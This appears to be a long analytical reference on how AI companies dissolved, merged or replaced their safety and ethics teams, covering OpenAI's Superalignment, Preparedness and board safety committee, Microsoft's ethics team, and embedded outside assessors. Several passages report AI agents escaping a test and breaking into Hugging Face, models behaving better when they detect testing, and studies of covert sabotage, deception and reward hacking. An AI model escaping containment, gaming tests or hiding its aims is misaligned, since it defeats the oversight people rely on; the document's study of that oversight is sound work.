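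Later that month, OpenAI announced a board committee on safety and security, but its task was to advise on the company's projects, not to continue the team's research.

### The research and the people

The team had published some work in its ten months. Kahn describes one result, a December 2023 paper on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one. The experiment was a stand-in for the problem the team cared about, in which people are the weaker side. If a strong model learned only to copy its supervisor's mistakes, human supervision of a superintelligent system would look hopeless. The researchers had some encouraging success, but a weaker model is still a rough substitute for a person supervising something far more intelligent.

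One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. This is plausible, since the plan involved training and testing large models, but nobody knows whether those ideas would have worked.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar projects. Some of the research therefore continued after the team was dissolved, but without its own budget or leaders whose main job was to argue for it.

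Many of the company's other safety researchers left that year. Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the safety of future, highly capable AI, a wider group than the Superalignment team, and that only about 16 remained by August. His estimate was informed, but he was a critic of the company and had already left when he gave it. Goldman names the cofounder John Schulman among those who left, along with Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

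Campbell's team, AGI Readiness, also closed. She testified that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve the team and that its members could look for other jobs in the company. She found none that would let her do the work she wanted and left. (The Mendocino Voice's account of her testimony also dates the end of the Superalignment team to late 2024, but the reports from May of that year are more reliable.) A researcher who came to study a particular danger may still decide to leave, even if another job in the company would protect their income.

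### Why the team ended

The shortage of computing power is the best documented possible cause. Leike complained of it publicly, and everyone Kahn interviewed agreed that the team received far less than OpenAI had promised. One said the trouble had started at the beginning, and Murati's reported remark that the commitment was never realistic supports this. Sutskever was still on the board in those first months, so even a board member had not obtained the promised compute. But a company can keep an underfunded team for years, so the shortage doesn't explain why OpenAI closed this one in May 2024.

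The two leaders' resignations explain the timing, since OpenAI broke up the team within days, but they explain the decision itself less well. The company could have promoted one of the 25 remaining researchers or hired someone else, and the team had already managed without Sutskever for six months. The reason he later gave for leaving had little to do with the team's budget. According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, he said in a 2025 deposition that he "had a big new vision". He went on to start the company Safe Superintelligence.

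The board crisis hurt the team more than Sutskever's absence from daily work would suggest. According to Kahn's sources, he was the only team member with enough influence inside OpenAI to win arguments over compute. Five of those sources said access to compute got worse after November 2023. This fits with the account of the person who said the shortage existed from the start, since it could have worsened later. The crisis also changed the board. Kokotajlo told Goldman that three directors who cared about the safety of advanced AI had lost their seats, and Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

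The crisis resulted partly from older disagreements. Fortune (2023) relayed anonymous reports that Altman and Sutskever had disagreed about how quickly to sell AI products and how to limit the harm they might do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, later said that Sutskever had wanted to spend significant resources on safety and that Altman had not, though Hinton did not work at OpenAI. In The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever's testimony at the Musk trial dates the start of the conflict to well before the crisis. Sutskever, one of the team's leaders, was probably already collecting evidence against Altman, the chief executive, when OpenAI announced the pledge in July 2023.

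The board crisis therefore best explains the timing of the team's collapse, and the missing compute explains why the team was so vulnerable. It had to ask for chips every quarter, and its best advocate had just lost a fight with the chief executive. With a fixed, audited share of the company's compute, Leike would not have needed a cofounder's influence to get the chips that OpenAI had already promised. That share would not have repaired relations between Sutskever and Altman, though, and Leike might still have resigned over the company's other priorities.

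## Separate team or shared duty: Microsoft in 2023 and OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024 and gave the remaining researchers other jobs in the company. Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team a year earlier, and Meta and Google had since moved responsible AI staff into other divisions. OpenAI kept reorganizing its safety teams, and in August 2026 it publicly disagreed with the Financial Times about whether one of them still existed.

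Both companies said they wanted the people who study a product's risks to work closer to the people who build it. Critics replied that someone who may have to object to a launch shouldn't work for the manager responsible for it.

### What Microsoft's team did

Microsoft's ethics and society team was largest in 2020, when it had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers. A separate Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules and principles. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a former employee who said people would read the principles and respond, "I don't know how this applies." The ethics and society team showed product staff how to apply them and made rules for areas that had none. It also designed Judgment Call, a role-playing game that helped designers imagine the harms a system might cause and discuss them during development.

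In 2022 the team wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, a Microsoft tool that uses an OpenAI model to make pictures from text. In tests, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team proposed blocking the names of living artists. It also suggested a marketplace where searching for an artist would bring up that artist's own work for sale.

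Employees say Microsoft adopted neither idea before it launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if the company made other changes. The memo warned of damage to artists and also to Microsoft's brand. Ethics staff at other companies had found that kind of business argument most effective.

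### From thirty people to none

In the same month as the launch, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people and transferred most of the others within the company. In a meeting recording that Platformer obtained, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, attributed the cut to "very very high" pressure from chief executive Satya Nadella and chief technology officer Kevin Scott to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft had already done to society. Montgomery said he didn't think he would, because "the pressures remain the same".

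Montgomery denied that the team was going away. He said it was "evolving" and that more of the effort would come from within the product teams. The remaining members found that they were too few to carry out their plans. On March 6, 2023, about five months later, they joined a video call for an update from Montgomery and learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team. The company was laying off 10,000 people at the time.

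The team therefore went through three of the endings described at the start of this reference: absorption of most of its staff, a few months of hollowing out, and then dissolution. Montgomery's explanation is strong evidence about the absorption, because he was speaking to the staff concerned and not to the press. It is weaker evidence about the closure in March, which the layoffs may partly explain. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, noted that companies cutting staff look first at jobs that seem redundant. But the last seven people's jobs seemed redundant partly because Microsoft had already moved their colleagues and much of the work into product teams.

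Microsoft had a lot to gain from moving quickly. It told investors that every percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Team members said that they had generally tried to support product development, but that executives lost interest in long-term questions as competition intensified.

### What Microsoft kept

Microsoft's defense was that it had moved ethics work and added to it. The Office of Responsible AI survived, and a Microsoft spokesperson told Meyer that the company had expanded it and that the office reviewed sensitive uses of AI across the company as well as writing principles. Microsoft said it had also added people in product teams to make sure those teams followed the principles.

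Microsoft gave no number in either of its public statements that March. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, wrote that nearly 350 people at the company worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later, Microsoft's first Responsible AI Transparency Report put the total at more than 400, more than half of them full time. Losing seven people was a small change in headcount, and the company more than made up for it within a year.

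The figures support Microsoft's claim that it was investing more, but they don't show whether anyone took over the old team's task. Checking that a product meets existing rules is different from looking for harms that the rules don't mention yet. The memo on artists was an example of the second kind of work. A staff total counts people who do either kind equally, along with engineers for whom responsible AI is only part of the job.

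Joanna Bryson, a member of Google's advisory council in 2019, thought Microsoft had sincerely tried to spread ethical principles through the company, which she had seen on a visit several years earlier. But she told Meyer that the arrangement was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the center. Her worry is plausible because product teams hire new people and change their goals every few months, and a central team can keep reminding them of the principles. Nobody outside Microsoft has published evidence that would test it, such as how often product teams raised ethical problems before and after 2023.

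### Meta in 2023 and Google in 2024

Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The team dated from 2019 and had already shrunk in a reorganization earlier in 2023. Most of the remaining members joined the group building Meta's generative AI products, and others went to a group working on AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in responsible AI and that the former members would still support such work across the company. This was a clear case of absorption, because most of the people who had studied the risks of Meta's AI now worked for the managers building its newest products.

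Google made two different changes in 2024. In January, WIRED reported that the company had split its Responsible Innovation team, which made the first assessment of projects under Google's AI Principles. The team had about 30 people and had carried out more than 500 reviews the year before. About nine-tenths of them moved to trust and safety, a central department that fights abuse of Google's services, so they still worked outside the product teams. The change in April was much more like Microsoft's. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that responsible AI teams in the research division would move to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, to be closer to where it builds its models.

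### OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, the senior adviser who led the work, resigned after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Obsolete's *End of an Era* summarizes Brundage's view that OpenAI was not ready to develop, release and govern such systems safely.

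Brundage's own farewell, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, was less hostile than this may suggest. He wrote that whether OpenAI would be ready in time depended on its safety culture, on regulation and on how difficult the technical problems proved. He called recent additions to the board "steps in the right direction". He also hoped to publish a paper with the company on levels of AI, a framework his team had been developing because he thought the term "AGI" made people think of a single threshold.

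Rosie Campbell, the team member who later testified at the Musk trial, had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, possible sentience in digital systems, and rules for AI agents. When she left, she was grateful to OpenAI for supporting such unusual research. A company can absorb some of these tasks more easily than others. A product team needs a test for dangerous capabilities before it can launch a model, so someone will probably keep running it. No launch depends on knowing whether the world is ready for AGI, so probably only a team that owns no product is likely to keep studying that question.

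Sam Altman announced the next team, Mission Alignment, on September 25, 2024, the day Mira Murati said she was leaving, and put Joshua Achiam in charge. Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in recent weeks, moved its seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". Achiam had left the company by August.

Mission Alignment's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The "alignment" in its name did not refer to technical work of the kind the Superalignment team did. Reports often treated its closure as the loss of another safety team, a doubtful label. Safety is part of OpenAI's mission, and a team that promotes the mission could in principle tell executives when they were departing from it. But promoting the mission is different from judging whether a model is safe to release, and no public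 account describes the team testing a model or recommending for or against a launch.

Mission Alignment is therefore a borderline oversight body at best, and it should count for less than Superalignment or Preparedness in a list of the safety teams OpenAI has closed. Closing it may still have mattered to staff who wanted someone senior to speak for the mission.

### Safety and research under one vice president

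In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff about the change in a memo. Stan (2026), relaying the news from Wired in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that OpenAI had already put safety under a research leader once in the previous two years.

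Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after the restructuring. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head in 2024. His responsibilities included testing models for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain took over while the company looked for a permanent replacement.

Ethics staff can often measure a harm but not get it fixed. A joint head of research and safety could solve this problem. If a safety researcher finds a fault in a new model, the joint head can order the model's developers to repair it, without negotiation between departments.

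Glaese is also responsible for research results. If repairing the fault would delay a major model by two months, Glaese has to weigh the delay against the risk. When safety and research had separate heads, a serious disagreement was more likely to reach an executive above both, who would hear each side from the person whose job was to argue it. With one person heading both, the executives above may hear only the compromise.

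### Was the Preparedness team dissolved?

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and worked out how to prevent one. It was the closest thing the company had to a central office for dangerous capabilities. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, OpenAI established the team in December 2023. Its framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

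The team often changed leaders. OpenAI reassigned the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work. Candela later stepped down. In February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to lead the team.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. A few weeks before the team was disbanded, the company's AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, the kind of extreme event the team existed to anticipate. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and it described the change as streamlining before the sale, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

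OpenAI then denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW, which had published its article without asking the company for comment and later said it should have asked. The spokesperson added that OpenAI had strong research leaders for each area of risk, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Most of the facts in the two accounts are compatible:

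| Question | Financial Times report | OpenAI's reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work continue? | Yes, divided by subject | Yes | Agreed |
| Who is responsible for biological and cyber risks? | Senior staff in existing teams | Research leaders for each field | Agreed |
| To whom do they report? | Not specified | Saachi Jain, the head of safety | Stated by OpenAI, and nobody has disputed it |
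| What does the team's former head do? | Studies AI that improves itself | Self-improvement is one of the fields with its own leader | Compatible |
| Does the Preparedness team still exist? | No | Yes | Contested |

The details about Scandinaro and the division by subject come from 凤凰网's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times article. Constantin adds that nobody appears to have lost a job.

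Whether OpenAI dissolved the team depends on whether Preparedness is still a distinct unit, which would normally have its own head, members and shared work. In its reply, OpenAI named Jain as a common superior, but Jain is in charge of safety generally, and OpenAI did not say who leads Preparedness itself. On the public evidence, OpenAI absorbed the team and so dissolved it. The company could refute this quite easily by naming the team's head and members and describing what they still do as a group.

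OpenAI may also be using "team" more loosely, to mean everyone who works on catastrophic risks. In that sense the team still exists and the spokesperson's denial is true. OpenAI and the newspaper may therefore disagree only about the word, and not about how the company is organized.

A more important question is who now combines the specialists' findings, since separate assessments can miss dangers that arise from a combination of skills. For example, a model might be moderately good at both biology and breaking into computers. The biology specialist may decide that the model's knowledge is not dangerous as long as certain laboratory controls hold, while the cyber specialist concludes that it can't attack a well-defended company. Both may approve the model even though it could break into a poorly defended laboratory and get around the controls the biologist was relying on.

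Constantin concluded that no single team now has the whole picture. This may be an overstatement, because Jain receives reports from every field and the internal Safety Advisory Group still recommends what safeguards a model needs. But Jain has many other duties, and an advisory group depends on analysis that others prepare. If nobody's main job is to look for combinations of risks, people are more likely to miss them.

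There is also evidence that the function survived. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of its Astra model at the start of October 2026, about two months after the reported break-up, because the model had failed the company's own safety tests. Shelving a launch is expensive, and a company that no longer cared about the test results would be unlikely to do it. However, staff at several AI companies were publicly warning of catastrophe at the time, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do without such warnings.

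### The argument for absorption

The case for dividing a safety team among other teams has three premises. Each has some support, and each meets a different objection.

**Ethics specialists who sit with the engineers hear about a design earlier**, while it is still easy to change. Axon's outside board had complained that it heard too late. Specialists who belong to the product group also don't have to search for colleagues willing to cooperate.

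The objection is that noticing a problem is only useful if the specialist can safely report it, and a product manager with a launch date to meet may also decide the specialist's pay and promotion. Embedded specialists also see only one product, so they may not realize that others have the same fault. A company could keep most of the benefit by seating specialists with product teams while a central office employs them and judges their performance. Few companies that announce such a move say which manager will judge the specialists, though this probably matters more than where they sit.

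**Separate teams can create rivalry.** After OpenAI broke up the Superalignment team in 2024, several AI safety experts told The Information that separating it from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Engineers who see safety researchers as opponents may tell them less, and the researchers' reports may then go unread. The experts' view carries more weight because they were not OpenAI spokespeople.

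But some conflict comes from the work itself. Someone who recommends delaying a model will annoy the people who want to release it, even if they all work in the same department. Much of the Superalignment team's trouble came from a shortage of chips. A merger leaves that shortage in place but puts one manager in charge of dividing the chips, so outsiders are less likely to hear about the disputes. The Information also thought critics had good reason to be skeptical, since the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power.

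Microsoft's case also weighs against this premise. Members of the ethics and society team said they had tried to help product groups, and the public reports describe no feud between the two. Microsoft broke up the team anyway. Montgomery blamed the pressure to move fast.

**Everyone becomes responsible.** A separate ethics team can give engineers an excuse to treat ethics as somebody else's problem. Microsoft said its specialists were accountable for applying its AI principles "along with all of us at Microsoft". If thousands of engineers really looked for harms, they would find far more than a team of 30.

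The usual objection to a shared duty is that each person can easily neglect it. Engineers have other goals that their managers measure every quarter. The interviews in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* showed that ethics workers struggled to get attention in companies organized around product launches, and that their results were hard to express in the numbers those companies reward. People who raised ethical problems therefore took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalized groups. Absorption can increase this risk, because an engineer who objects to a feature may seem to be neglecting their job, whereas a member of an ethics team was hired to raise such objections.

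Shared responsibility works better when the duty is specific. For example, if the software that tests every change automatically reports fairness measurements, engineers will see them. If a company also sets a limit and names who must act when a result exceeds it, the duty can survive without a central team. OpenAI's tests for biological and cyber risks could work this way. The Microsoft team's discovery about living artists could not have come from such a system, because nobody had yet written a test for it.

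Interview studies are limited evidence because the people who agree to talk about ethics work are mostly those who do it, and they have an interest in showing that it needs more support. Product managers might describe the same teams as slow or unclear about what they wanted. But some interviewees were content to let product managers make the final decision, which makes their complaints about access and time more credible.

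Absorption also has a drawback not covered by the three premises: some of the specialists leave. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the departures from OpenAI in 2024 were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". If a company moves seven specialists to seven different teams, they keep their jobs but lose the colleagues who understood their work. If three of them resign over the next year, three teams have no specialist, and nobody may notice because no department has visibly shrunk.

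### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October 2026 and explained why in The Atlantic. His argument supports having both a separate team and a shared duty, whereas the companies chose between them as if one were enough. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

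Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hardworking and did not accuse them of bad faith, but he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not being careful enough. OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his view that this approach makes failures inevitable and that their consequences grow as the technology becomes more capable. He cited the escape of OpenAI's agents during testing as an example.

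He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". These measures are meant to keep an ordinary human error from leading to disaster, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*. An airliner, for example, has two pilots and several independent instruments, so one person's mistake or one faulty device is rarely fatal.

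In a company, redundancy means that a central team rechecks some of what specialists in the product teams have checked. Suppose the specialists miss 20 of every 100 serious problems, and the central team misses a fifth of the problems that reach it. If the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, the central team catches 16 of the 20, and 4 get past both groups. A manager who abolishes the central team to avoid duplicated work saves some salaries but lets through all 20, five times as many.

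The benefit depends on the groups failing for different reasons. Suppose both groups miss 15 of the 20 problems because a rushed schedule leaves them too little time to test. The central team can then catch only four of the other five, so 16 problems still reach the public. Two teams that answer to the same executive and work to the same launch date may therefore provide much less protection than they appear to. That risk is a stronger reason for separate management than the general claim that independent people are wiser.

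Robinson's argument was mainly about speed and culture, and public reports of his essay do not mention him asking OpenAI to restore a particular team. The conclusion about separate teams follows from his reasoning, but he may not have drawn it. A new team that had to work at the same pace as the old one would not have solved the problem he described.

The comparison with nuclear plants also has weaknesses. Engineers have run similar reactors for decades and know many of the ways they fail, whereas an AI company may release several new models in a year, each with abilities its predecessor lacked. Several layers of checking don't help if every layer tests for the wrong danger. Redundancy can also make people careless, because each reviewer assumes another will find the mistake. Robinson answered part of this by saying that AI companies don't yet know how to work so carefully, "but other people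 do", and could teach them. That seems right about procedures such as isolating test systems, which failed in the Hugging Face incident, but it is less convincing for dangers that no other industry has faced.

In its reply, OpenAI said it was strengthening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring of models in use. It also promised not to let its models become more capable than it could safely manage. Outside testing is the most useful backup among these measures because the testers do not report to OpenAI's research managers, although the company still decides what they may see.

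Microsoft kept a second layer of internal review after March 2023, the Office of Responsible AI, which reviewed sensitive uses from outside the product teams. At OpenAI, the leaders for biology, cyber and self-improvement report to Jain, and under the July memo the safety teams report to Glaese. If Glaese misjudges a risk, the people below can object, but they have to either persuade Glaese, who made the decision, or take their objection to the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee.

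## When a successor restores what was lost: OpenAI's board safety committee

OpenAI staff who disagree with the head of research and safety can take their objection to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The directors created the committee on May 28, 2024, eleven days after Bloomberg reported the end of the Superalignment team. Superalignment did research on controlling future AI systems, while the committee's job was to advise the other directors on OpenAI's projects and operations. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) nonetheless described the committee as a new team with "the same charge" as the old one. The committee still does no research, but it has since gained the power to halt a release, which Superalignment never had.

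### Six questions about a successor

Reconstitution, or setting up a new body to take over the tasks of one that ended, can restore a great deal or almost nothing. Six questions help to tell which:

1. Does the successor have the same task?
2. Does it have at least equal powers?
3. Does it have comparable staff and money?
4. Is it independent of the executives whose decisions it judges?
5. Can it get the information it needs, even if those executives would rather it didn't?
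6. Does it have a duty to publish?

The invented company replaced its ten-person safety office with a five-member release council. Suppose the council can block a release, which the office could not, but meets once a month and relies on test results from the product managers. Nobody independent tests the chatbot any more, and a simple count of yes and no answers would not show this. The question about the task matters most because the council can block a release only over faults that somebody finds.

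### From advice to a power to halt

OpenAI's committee started with very little independence. Board chair Bret Taylor led it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. OpenAI also put five of its technical leaders on the committee, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security, so six of the nine members worked for the company (OpenAI, 2024). The four directors made up half of the eight-person board they were advising, as The Information pointed out. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety procedures within 90 days.

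After the review, OpenAI changed the membership. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the new chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, along with Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, reported that Altman was leaving. Taylor and the five employees were not on the new list either. The chief executive no longer sat on a committee that judged his decisions. However, the committee also lost the people who knew the models best, so its members would depend on briefings from the company's leaders.

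OpenAI also gave the committee authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee would exercise this oversight "along with the full board", so it was unclear whether its four members could delay a model if the other directors, including Altman, disagreed.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The safety committee now belongs to the foundation's board. Under conditions that two state attorneys general negotiated, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release.

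### Two formal requests

The best public evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial in May 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Kolter also said that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that the company had not pushed back.

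This is much better evidence than a written power that nobody has used. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, why, or for how long. A two-day wait for a test result hardly affects OpenAI, but holding back a major model for two months could lose it customers. And because the company agreed each time, nobody has seen what happens when an executive refuses.

OpenAI's best-known delay, of its Astra model, may not have involved the committee. OpenAI announced the delay on September 28, 2026, after its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behavior. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and does not mention the committee. If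 Jain's staff and the executives made the decision themselves, it is a good sign for safety at OpenAI but little evidence about the committee.

Power over releases also helps little when a model does harm during testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, on June 27 OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched the server and resumed testing three days later. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it could have asked questions at any of these points. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

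### How much the committee restores

The committee has not taken over Superalignment's task, but other teams may have taken over some of the research. Kolter testified that these teams were doing part of the work of Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial for The Verge. That figure includes people who write rules for model behavior or investigate particular problems, so it does not show how many study future systems. His testimony also predates the reorganizations of July and August.

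The committee has more formal power than the team did. Jan Leike could warn, complain and resign, but he couldn't stop a launch. However, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security". For example, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI needed the committee's consent to restart its largest training run on August 28, 2026.

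The committee's role in OpenAI's safety rules may also have weakened. In September 2024, OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework that the committee would approve. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, staff present important updates to the committee "for oversight", which may let it comment on a change but not refuse it. OpenAI could reply that these are different frameworks and that the committee would object if it saw a serious problem.

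The committee has far fewer staff than the team it followed. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to give out grants. At the trial, Taylor described the foundation as "not a research organization". The committee may get help from OpenAI's own employees, but they work for the executives it is supposed to judge. In the Hugging Face incident alone, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, of which a few directors with other jobs could read only a small sample.

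The committee became more independent when Altman left it in 2024, but it is still not fully independent. In early September 2026, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so any other committee member who voted to delay a model would share responsibility for the business that lost money as a result.

The committee receives regular technical reports and meets safety staff, which gives it some protection against a misleading briefing. Employees can also write to it, as the three researchers OpenAI fired did in October. But the committee has no investigators, so it still learns mostly what the company's leaders and staff choose to report.

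The safety committee has no known duty to publish its decisions. OpenAI kept its promise to release the recommendations from the first review, but outsiders learned of the two formal delay requests only because Elon Musk sued. The Superalignment team, by contrast, published research that other scientists could check.

The committee is therefore a useful addition to OpenAI's safety structure but a poor replacement for Superalignment. If researchers never learn to detect a model that hides its intentions, such a model could pass every test, and the committee would have no reason to block it.

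### Paul Christiano joins

Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to the method of training chatbots on human preferences. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and advised the US government's center for testing AI models. The OpenAI Foundation said he had joined its board and would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He and Kolter therefore do not serve as directors of both the foundation and the company, as other directors do.

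In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He described these figures as rough personal beliefs, not the output of a model. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining the board because OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

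Christiano's appointment probably makes it harder for executives to get a weak technical argument past the committee. But it does not give the committee a research staff, and he has one vote among several. The appointment also limits what he can do for the government, because he will take no part in its work on OpenAI or in any of its model evaluations.

He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the rest of the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is a sensible standard, but the committee does not yet meet it. If the committee published the date, reason and length of each delay it requested, outsiders could begin to judge whether it was working.

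### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would send researchers to work inside the company. These *embedded assessors* come closer to restoring Superalignment's research than the committee does. The Superalignment team had planned to search models for bad behavior and examine their internal workings for warning signs, and the assessors will do some of both.

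Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a three-part, nonprofit-style case for earlier access.

A dangerous model may do harm inside the company long before its release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the argument, since a test of the finished model would have come too late to prevent it.

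OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organizations. Each has a different subject:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six people who will stay for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring.
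- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward without doing what its developers wanted.
- Goodfire will examine the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than independent judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work. He also notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests Goodfire values its independence.

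### The terms of access

The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the reasoning those models write before answering. They will also see selected tests and many records of earlier training. OpenAI pays for computing power and provides equipment and desks, but Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI approves each person Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

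Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that one of these models was deceiving its testers, the public would not learn this from the report, but the Safety and Security Committee would, because it receives an unredacted version. This arrangement could make up for one of the committee's main weaknesses, which is that it has no known researchers of its own. The assessors can't stop anything themselves, but the committee has the power to act on what they find.

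The committee also hears disputes between Transluce and OpenAI about access or redactions. Transluce first tells its contact at the company and can then go to executives and the committee. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly. This is better than leaving the final decision to executives, but Transluce mentions no deadline for resolving a dispute, and a three-week dispute would use up half of a six-week assessment.

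Apollo can publish what an employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

### Narrower than promised

On September 12, 2026, soon after Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI's outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack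 messages.

Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee with a serious worry therefore can't count on speaking to them in confidence. This rule is particularly discouraging so soon after OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, who said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR.

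OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed yet for this kind of assessment and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who works on outside assessments at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

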